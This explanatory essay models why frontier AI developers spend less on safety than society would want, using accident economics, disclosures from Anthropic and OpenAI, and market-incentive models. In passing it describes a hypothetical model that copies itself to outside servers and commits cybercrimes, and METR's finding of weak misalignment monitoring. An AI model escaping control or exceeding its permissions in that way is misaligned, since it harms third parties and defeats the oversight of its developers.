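# Why AI developers spend less on safety than society would want

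## The developer's best level of safety spending and society's

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and spend part of their resources on keeping those models from causing harm. Economic theory predicts that they will spend less on this than would be best for society. A company pays for all of its own safety work, but when one of its systems causes a large accident, much of the damage falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. The company has no financial reason to consider damage it won't have to pay for when it decides how much to spend on safety. Economists apply the same reasoning to oil rigs and nuclear plants. The size of the shortfall in AI depends on several features of the business, a few of which increase spending.

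### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time a developer uses to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments launched after a 2023 summit, describes what this work involves. Developers map out how someone might misuse a model (threat modelling), test it for dangerous capabilities, and pay people to attack it in search of weaknesses (red-teaming). They also monitor models after release and do research, for instance on why a model produces the outputs it does.

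Computing power is scarce, so the definition of safety spending includes it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. A chip that runs a safety experiment earns no revenue and does not advance the next model, so safety spending can include forgone sales as well as direct payments. Gan's starting scenario assumes that safety gets 5 percent of computing power. This is not an estimate of what companies actually spend, which is less clear.

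Much of what developers call safety makes the product more reliable. Models still invent facts, write faulty code and give bad medical advice. Developers reduce these failures by, for example, having a model search a database before it answers. The failures are frequent and mostly small, and users notice them, so a developer learns fairly quickly whether a fix worked.

Work to prevent rare catastrophes has no such feedback. A developer can go years without a catastrophe and still not know whether it has done enough or has been lucky. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider even human extinction plausible. Some methods, such as training a model on deliberately difficult inputs, are used for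 both kinds of safety work, so a company's total safety budget is a poor guide to how much it spends on preventing catastrophes.

### Customers and strangers

Who gets hurt also matters. A customer accident harms the people or firms that bought the product, while a third-party accident harms people who had no dealings with the seller. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2002) treats the two separately in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, contrasting a water heater that ruptures and damages its buyer's property with a gasoline truck that explodes and damages homes along the road.

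*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an AI version of each accident. In the customer accident, a firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform that causes widespread shutdowns. In the third-party accident, a model that its developer is still testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

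Customers can punish a careless seller by leaving or paying less. The victims of the escaped model have no purchases to withhold, but they can sue or ask the government to regulate. A customer accident can be a catastrophe as well as a reliability problem. Trout's coding bug, for example, could easily cost more than $100 million. The same bug can also be both a customer accident and a third-party accident, because businesses that depend on the broken platform may never have dealt with the agent's developer.

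### The running model

The standard economic analysis of accidents adds the cost of taking care to the expected harm that remains. In Shavell's example, an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, its probability is 15 percent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because it has the lowest total, although high care would prevent more accidents. The best level of safety therefore leaves some risk, because past some point further precautions cost more than the expected harm they prevent.

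The running model applies this to an AI catastrophe. A developer spends s, in billions of dollars, on preventing it. The probability that it happens anyway is

p(s) = p0·e^(−ks)

where p0 is the probability with no safety spending and k measures how well spending works. The exponential means that every additional billion removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. With k = 1, each billion removes about 63 percent of it. If the catastrophe happens, society as a whole loses H, and the developer's own share of that loss is L.

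The standard values are p0 = 1%, k = 1 per $ billion, H = $10 trillion and L = $500 billion. They are round numbers for illustration, but not arbitrary. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same exponential shape and a baseline risk of 1 percent over roughly the next decade. Jones also notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths, fewer than the 1.3 million Americans who died of Covid-19, so H describes a disaster far short of extinction. The standard L is about half of Anthropic's valuation, which the Associated Press reported as $965 billion in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). L is limited because a company cannot lose more than it has.

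The developer wants to minimize s + p(s)·L, while society wants to minimize the same sum with H in place of L.

To find the developer's best level, suppose it has already spent s and is considering a little more. One more dollar lowers its expected loss by k·p(s)·L dollars, since spending removes the fraction k of the remaining risk per billion. While that saving exceeds one dollar, spending more pays. Once it falls below one dollar, spending more loses money. The best level lies where the saving is exactly one dollar:

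k·p(s)·L = 1

Writing out p(s) gives k·p0·L·e^(−ks) = 1. Multiplying both sides by e^(ks) gives

e^(ks) = k·p0·L

and taking the natural logarithm of both sides, then dividing by k, gives

s = ln(k·p0·L)/k

This is the private optimum, the level of safety spending that leaves the developer best off. Replacing L with H gives the social optimum, ln(k·p0·H)/k, where one more dollar of safety spending reduces total expected harm by one dollar.

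With the standard values, k·p0·L is 1 × 0.01 × 500 = 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the developer spends about $1.6 billion. For society, k·p0·H is 1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so society would want about $4.6 billion. The table shows both sums as spending rises.

| Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's spending plus expected loss ($ billion) | Expected harm to society ($ billion) | Society's total: spending plus expected harm ($ billion) |
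|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 0.37% | 2.8 | 37 | 38 |
| 1.6 (private optimum) | 0.2% | 2.6 | 20 | 21.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.05% | 3.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4.6 (social optimum) | 0.01% | 4.7 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 6.0 | 0.002% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

Spending the missing $3 billion on safety would cut expected harm from about $20 billion to about $1 billion. This would leave society $16 billion better off but the developer about $2 billion worse off. At the point where the developer stops spending, one more dollar would reduce its own expected losses by one dollar and society's by twenty.

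Subtracting one optimum from the other gives the size of the gap. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, so k and p0 cancel inside it and leave

gap = ln(H/L)/k

The gap between what the developer and society would want to spend depends only on how many times larger society's loss is than the developer's and on how well safety spending works (k). If the baseline risk p0 were 2 percent, both would want to spend $0.7 billion more, and the gap would stay at $3 billion. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree about the size of the shortfall. If k were half as large, however, the gap would double to $6 billion.

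The exception is when k·p0·L is 1 or less. The first dollar of safety spending then doesn't pay for itself, so the developer spends nothing. At the standard values, this happens when L is $100 billion or less. The shortfall is then the entire socially optimal amount, so it depends on p0.

### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. In the running model, the externality is H minus L, or $9.5 trillion. The developer bears $1 of every $20 of expected harm.

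Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing illustrates the two quantities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the document has little on the risks to everybody else. This is roughly what one should expect, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors about L, and developers don't have to produce a comparable document that adds up H.

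Externalities can also be benefits, and some safety work produces a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They argue that markets may undersupply AI safety, like other public goods, because the company pays the cost but cannot capture the whole benefit. Each company may also wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

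The label "public good" fits some safety work better than the rest. A published method for detecting deception in models is close to a pure public good, because any rival can adopt it. If the developer keeps the method secret, it becomes a club good, which many could share but only members can use. A team that monitors one company's own model helps that company directly. A lower risk of catastrophe is fully public, however it is achieved, because a developer cannot protect its shareholders from a pandemic without also protecting other people.

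### What the model leaves out

The running model has one possible accident, which does a fixed amount of harm. Real developers face many possible accidents, and some safety work limits the damage without making an accident less likely. The model also holds fixed how much AI the developer builds. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does a risky activity from how much of it they do, and a developer that tests carefully may still release more AI, or release it sooner, than society would want.

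Nobody knows p0 or k. Jones treats the baseline risk, p0, as between zero and 2 percent, but cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent. The gap doesn't depend on p0, provided the developer and society use the same value. They may not, because Trout expects the founders of young AI companies to be overconfident. A developer that estimated the risk at half its true level would spend $0.9 billion instead of $1.6 billion, widening the gap by $0.7 billion.

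The exponential shape may be the most doubtful assumption, and it probably understates the gap. Under it, each halving of the risk costs the same $0.7 billion. If the easy improvements come first instead, so that the first halving costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion, the developer would spend $1.2 billion and society would want it to spend $9 billion. Jones considers another case, in which money can remove only part of the risk. If half of the risk cannot be removed, both best levels of spending fall by $0.7 billion and the gap does not change, but $50 billion of expected harm remains however much anyone spends.

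Finally, the model assumes that the developer maximises profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) obliges it to balance shareholders' interests with "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". OpenAI converted to the same legal form in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A developer with such a mission might give some weight to strangers' losses, but that weight would have to be quite large to close most of the gap. If it counted those losses at 5 percent of their value, it would spend $2.3 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. At 50 percent, it would spend about $4 billion.

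### Best for whom

"Privately optimal" can mean best for the firm, for its managers or for its owners. Used without qualification, the private optimum means the best level for the firm. L is then everything the company itself would lose, including lost business and damages.

Managers decide how much to spend, and their own losses differ from the firm's. If a catastrophe costs the firm $500 billion, its chief executive loses a job, a shareholding and a reputation. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* concerns this limit on how far corporations can penalise their employees. A manager who gave full weight to the firm's spending but only half weight to its loss would stop at $0.9 billion. A manager who cared about the public for its own sake would spend more than is in the firm's financial interest.

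How much safety spending an owner wants depends on what else they own. Someone whose whole fortune is in one developer cares about that developer's losses, but a pension fund with shares in a thousand companies also loses when an AI catastrophe damages the other 999. If the fund's other holdings would lose as much value as its stake in the developer, its L is in effect twice as large, and it would want the developer to spend $2.3 billion.

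The level of safety spending a company aims for therefore depends partly on who controls it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company through a special share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to protect its mission. Outside investors in such a company may want more or less safety spending but have little power to change it.

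### Which term each source changes

Most of the forces behind the gap raise or lower L. L is larger if customers would leave after an accident, because the developer would lose sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models safety that customers pay for, but it leaves out catastrophic risks. A company can't lose more than its assets, which caps L. Short horizons lower L, because a manager or investor who expects to be gone in three years gives less weight to a loss that may come in ten. L is larger for diversified investors, who own small parts of most companies, because it includes some of the harm to others.

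Research that rivals use for free affects p(s), because one developer's spending also lowers the chance of catastrophe at other firms, and the developer gets no credit for that. Competition to be first makes s more expensive, since a month of extra testing can lose a developer its market lead on top of the testing bill. Payoffs that reward risk change the sum that the decision-maker minimises. The expression s + p(s)·L gives equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar saved, but an investor who keeps the winnings from a success and can lose only the original stake does not weigh them equally.

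## How large the gap may be

The running model's best levels of safety spending, $1.6 billion for the developer and $4.6 billion for society, come from round numbers. Measuring the real gap requires knowing what safety spending is worth to society and how much developers spend. Economists' estimates of its worth range from nothing to a large part of national income, and developers disclose very little about their spending.

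### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). As a rough comparison, Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

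The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's model, a catastrophe that kills everyone may happen once, at the end of a ten-year period. Its probability is 1 percent without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left. The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the probability from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

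Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption (standard value) | Lower value: best share of GDP | Higher value: best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
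| Years until the catastrophe (10) | 5 years: 16.9% | 20 years: 10.2% |

Counting future people makes the largest single difference. Adding one future generation as large as the present one triples the value at stake and raises the best share to 29.5 percent. The best share falls if spending is either less or more effective than Jones assumes, because money that achieves little is not worth spending, and when it achieves a lot, less of it is needed.

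Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and hard to reduce. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, about $290 billion in the United States, is justified in most cases. Jones keeps that conclusion in the published version, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

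### A problem with the estimate

The percentages in the March 2025 version seem inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which at $10 million a life is worth $33,000, about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts the consumption people give up as if the sacrifice lasted one year instead of ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the baseline risk by ten. At a 1 percent risk, the best level of spending then falls to zero, because the first dollar prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10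 percent risk. Those two risks are the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so very large spending could still be right, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than Jones assumes.

The size of the gap probably depends most on how much safety spending lowers the risk. About 340 million people live in the United States, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least one in 3.4 million. On Jones's assumptions, the first billion lowers it by only about one in 8 million. Nobody has measured this effect, and Jones tries values across almost the whole possible range. If developers take the cheapest and most useful precautions first, the next billion could do far better than Jones's average. Spending is much more effective in the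 running model, where $0.7 billion halves the risk, than in Jones's model, where it takes a year's GDP (some $29 trillion) to remove half of the removable risk. That is why $4.6 billion is enough for society in the running model.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate that society would permanently give up at least 10 percent of annual consumption to eliminate the risk, even if the risk were as low as Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, has suggested. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their estimate is the most society would pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which no developer or government can guarantee. Whether society spends too little again depends on how much risk the money would remove.

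None of these estimates depends on much concern for the distant future. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do.

### What developers disclose

No frontier developer appears to publish its yearly safety spending in dollars or a full count of its safety staff. The best available figure is the share of computing power that one company, Anthropic, uses for safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, covers how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI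 research and development between July 13 and 20. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labelling of a single week's work.

Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit on what 6 percent could mean in dollars. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so operating costs were about $17.5 billion. If all of that had paid for research computing, 6 percent would be roughly $1 billion for the quarter. The true figure must be well below this, because the costs also include salaries, computing for customers and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Pay for safety staff would be in addition to this computing figure.

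Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026 for its stock market listing, reveals little about how much the company spends on safety research. In passages that Gan quotes, the company calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and says it assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan could work out only that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its spending on computing in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers safety research, capability research, internal use and free users. The amendment of November 2 put future commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but Rijo gives no breakdown by purpose.

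Company accounts don't record the revenue lost when a developer delays or restricts a product for safety, though this is a safety cost too. Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed releases and restricted early access to models so that safety measures could keep pace. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down its willingness to bear such costs to look like a normal business to investors. If so, the filing understates what Anthropic would give up for safety.

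Staff numbers would be of limited help in estimating the gap, because software now does much of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's measurements, describes automated monitoring that flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week. Only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Nolan reported that Anthropic also told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

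In the best-known promise about safety spending, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Because "to date" fixed the amount, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of today's amount is only 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

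OpenAI seems not to have kept even this smaller promise. It dissolved the responsible team, Superalignment, in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the same magazine that the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Those figures are more than two years old, and the more recent outside estimates of OpenAI's budget that Gan collects do not separate safety from other spending. They put research and development at about half of OpenAI's computing costs in 2025.

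### Why a low share does not prove a gap

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists proposed that companies put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, much more than six percent. But the gap depends on whether another dollar of safety spending would prevent more than a dollar of harm, which can't be determined from a share of the budget.

According to IT之家, Anthropic said when it published its 6 percent estimate that safety work usually takes less computing power than training a frontier model, so the figure doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month examining a small model draws a salary but uses very little computing power.

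Safety's share also depends on everything else the company does. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses to train new models and keeps safety spending the same, safety's share falls. In the running model, the best level of safety spending for society is $4.6 billion, which is about half a percent of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments, so a very small share could be ideal. If safety spending were a tenth as effective (k = 0.1), the best level for society would be $23 billion, but the developer would spend nothing.

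A developer can also change its reported safety share by changing what it counts as safety. One company might count research on making a model follow instructions as safety, while another might count it as product development, and both would be reporting honestly. A developer under pressure to reach a target would have an obvious reason to choose the wider definition.

### What researchers and evaluators think

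AI researchers can judge whether safety gets enough attention without knowing what developers spend on it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 70 percent said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. In smaller surveys with the same question, the share was 49 percent in 2016 and 69 percent in 2022.

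This is decent evidence that most researchers saw a shortfall, but it is three years old, and a respondent could want more safety research without thinking that companies in particular should pay for it. The answers also don't show how much more research respondents wanted. A 2025 survey by Severin Field found that 78 percent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but it covered only 111 AI experts, and that question was about attitudes, not money.

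An outside review of one developer's safety case gives more direct evidence. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

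On one reading of the review, weak capabilities keep the risk low, so p0 is small for now and modest spending on safeguards could be close to what society would want for July's models. But the same safeguards may not hold against stronger models, and safety research takes time to produce results, so a developer that waits for p0 to rise before spending may be too late.

Anthropic expects capabilities to keep rising quickly. Rijo reports that in the November 2 amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If that expectation is right, the condition METR relied on most will not last, and Anthropic will need better safeguards just to keep the risk where it was in July.

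## Safety that customers pay for

The best reason to think the gap between what developers spend on safety and what society would want may be small is that most of the people an AI product harms from day to day are its customers. They can leave or pay less, so the developer bears part of the harm as lost revenue, even without a court or regulator. Under the right conditions, this is enough to raise safety to the level society would want, or above it.

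### How buyers make a seller count harm

Suppose an AI agent does $1,000 of useful work a year for a business but makes errors that cost the business $100. A buyer who knows this will pay at most $900. If the developer can halve the errors for $30 per customer, it can raise the price by $50 and keep $20. It will keep improving safety until another dollar spent would save customers less than a dollar. If nobody else is at risk, that is also how much society would want it to spend.

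Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if markets work well and everyone has perfect information, companies should invest the socially optimal amount in product safety. For this to happen, they say, the developer must know how safe its product is, and buyers must know it too and act on it.

The limit that a company's assets put on L also doesn't apply to a lower price, because the company loses that revenue before any accident happens. Suppose customers would bear $1 trillion of the $10 trillion loss, could recover none of it in court, and knew exactly how the developer's spending changed the risk. The developer would then act as if L were $1.5 trillion and spend $2.7 billion instead of $1.6 billion. If customers bore all the harm that the developer didn't, the developer would spend as much on safety as society would want.

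Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky have argued that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability for accidents that harm customers. Trout cites evidence that stricter liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. This could be because customers already punish careless sellers, or because courts are slow or unpredictable.

### Why competition can push safety either way

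A safer product attracts customers from rivals, so a competing firm may spend more on safety than the safety is worth. Suppose a safety feature costs a firm $10 million and saves its customers $8 million, which the firm recovers through higher prices. The feature also attracts rivals' customers, who bring in $5 million of profit. The firm gains $3 million, but society loses $2 million because the $5 million of profit only moves from one firm to another.

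In Trout's summary of Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum's reviews of the economic theory, how much care competing firms take over product safety depends largely on how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's. If customers can switch easily enough, firms compete for them by being safer and take more care than is efficient. Otherwise, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and takes too little care.

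Competition can also make safety research unprofitable. A research project that costs $100 million and saves each customer $1 pays for itself at a firm with 150 million customers. If three firms split those customers equally, the project is worth only $50 million to each, so none will pay for it alone. Reputation also gives a firm less incentive to be careful when it has more competitors.

Both effects are plausible in AI. Many businesses can switch between models, which encourages developers to spend heavily on visible safety, but much safety work is research that developers must pay for up front.

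### One provider and several competing clients

Nikita Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* applies this theory to a common arrangement, in which one provider supplies a language model to several client firms that compete with each other. In Tsoy's example the clients are travel agencies. An agency's chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The provider has no direct loss. The game has four steps:

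1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backwards. A client's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

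Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the client's own. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data help a travel agency less than the agency's own data do. The term a is the cost that remains after perfect training, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how fast accidents fall as data grow. If data cost λ per unit, a client adds more until

βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1) = λ

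The left side is the amount the client saves from one more unit of data, so this is the same rule as in the running model, with a different curve. Here, A measures how much profit the client loses when its cost per unit rises.

The effect of competition lies in A. A client whose costs rise loses sales, and some of those sales go to its rivals. The client counts the whole loss, while the industry as a whole loses less because the rivals gain. A is therefore larger for a single client than for the industry, by a factor of

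(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of clients and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five clients and γ = 0.8, the factor is 3.7. If doubling the data halves the accidents (β = 1), each client aims for 1.9 times the level of safety training that would maximise the industry's profit.

Consumers also benefit from safety, because lower costs mean lower prices. Tsoy adds the value consumers get from their purchases to industry profit and calls the sum market welfare. Clients go beyond the level that maximises market welfare only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. This never happens with two clients. It takes at least three if γ is 0.8 and at least eight if γ is 0.5. With five clients and γ = 0.8, they overshoot by about 9 percent.

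Even this modest overshoot depends on a measure of welfare that omits the harm accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the efficient level of safety may be higher or lower. More training makes each sale safer, but it also makes the product cheaper, so clients sell more of it and cause more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

The provider's training, by contrast, improves the model for every client at once, so the return grows with the number of clients, and with enough clients, the provider does all the training. But it earns this return only through fees. If bargaining power is equal and clients pay a flat subscription, the provider collects half the value its safety work creates. If clients pay per token (a small chunk of text), it collects only about 35% in the five-client example, because a per-token fee discourages clients from using the model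 and costs them more than the provider receives.

The provider may therefore stop training too early. While clients are still adding their own training, a provider that collects half the value does a quarter of the best amount if ρ is 0.5. Total safety doesn't fall, because the clients make up the difference, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once. If clients have stopped adding training, the provider's shortfall does reduce safety. The clients would gain as a group by paying for more training, but they negotiate one at a time. Adding rival providers to the model lowers the fees and leaves the level of safety unchanged, as long as switching between them is costly.

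Tsoy models only frequent, smaller errors whose rate falls predictably as training data grow, and leaves out harm to strangers. Tsoy's model is a good argument that the market can pay for reliable chatbots, but it does not apply to the catastrophe in the running model.

### What AI buyers pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which he said "value trust and reliability." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but there is other evidence that buyers want protection from AI failures. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their AI products. Munich Re and several start-ups now sell insurance against AI failures. Trout, who works for one of those start-ups, argues that it is hard to call a market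 failing when it has both supply and demand for such cover. In 2025, however, the policies covered only small and medium accidents that harm customers.

Anthropic's stock market filing is weaker evidence. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company describes at length events that could damage its "reputation and brand", among other things. Companies routinely give investors such warnings, so this shows only that Anthropic knows it could lose customers. Its reputation for safety may also hurt the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns its stance might bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

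Buyers also care about price and quality, probably more than about safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models in a single month. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz links to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. A good safety record may sway a buyer choosing between two similar models, but it probably can't make up for a large difference in price or performance.

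Buyers can only pay for the safety they believe they are getting. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. She also says the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on chatbots' ordinary errors. If she is right about that, customer demand can't be the main reason for Anthropic's work on catastrophes, since ordinary errors are what customers notice.

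### Risks that buyers cannot see

Customers, like the developer, can learn little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a clean record. In the running model, a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and one that spends the socially optimal amount has a 99.99 percent chance, so a buyer can't tell the two apart by their records.

Inspecting an AI product doesn't help most buyers judge its safety either. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which consumers can't evaluate for themselves, and add that neural networks' decisions are notoriously hard to explain. Large business customers have more expertise, but they also use AI more widely and in ways that have hard-to-foresee consequences. They have to judge complex systems that change quickly, often without knowing what data the developer trained them on.

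Buyers who do worry about catastrophe may still not reward safety spending. If they think every developer is equally dangerous, they will pay all of them less, and a developer that spends another billion on safety will get none of it back. The developer's incentive depends on how much the price responds to its spending. Suppose the customers who stand to lose $1 trillion notice only a tenth of any reduction in risk. The developer then acts as if L were $600 billion and spends $1.8 billion, only $0.2 billion more than if customers noticed nothing.

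Trout finds a hint of this pattern in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which used two versions of a question about how much priority safety research should have. One version included work on biased AI among its examples of safety research. About as many respondents wanted more priority for safety research in that version as in the other, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That fits the theory, although some respondents may have considered bias less important.

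### Harm to people who are not customers

Some precautions protect both customers and strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Drivers will pay for good brakes, and pedestrians benefit. But if better brakes cost $100 and prevent $60 of expected harm to the people in the car and another $60 to pedestrians, a driver who ignores the benefit to pedestrians won't buy them.

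The same problem arises with AI. According to ABC News, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. A false tip can waste detectives' time and put an innocent person under suspicion, even if none of them are Anthropic's customers.

Customers may prefer a less safe product. Anthropic says in its filing that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. An ordinary business gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help these people, and it loses a little whenever the safeguard blocks a legitimate request by mistake. Microsoft faced a similar problem with facial recognition, which some buyers could use to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. Microsoft called for regulation that would require all companies to invest in safeguards.

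### A reputation that the whole industry shares

When the public can't tell careful developers from careless ones, an accident at one company damages them all. A careless company saves money on precautions and still benefits from the trust the others have earned.

Suppose there are five developers, and a catastrophe at any one of them would cost each of the five $500 billion. Each developer considers only its own loss and spends $1.6 billion on prevention. Together the five would lose $2.5 trillion, so as a group they would want each developer to spend $3.2 billion. If they cooperated purely in their own interest, they would therefore close just over half of the $3 billion gap.

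Developers with good intentions also have reason to check each other's judgement. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and releasing it, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

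In 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and American nuclear operators found out how much they depended on each other. According to Trout, who draws largely on Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other*, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which hurt its profits and slowed its expansion.

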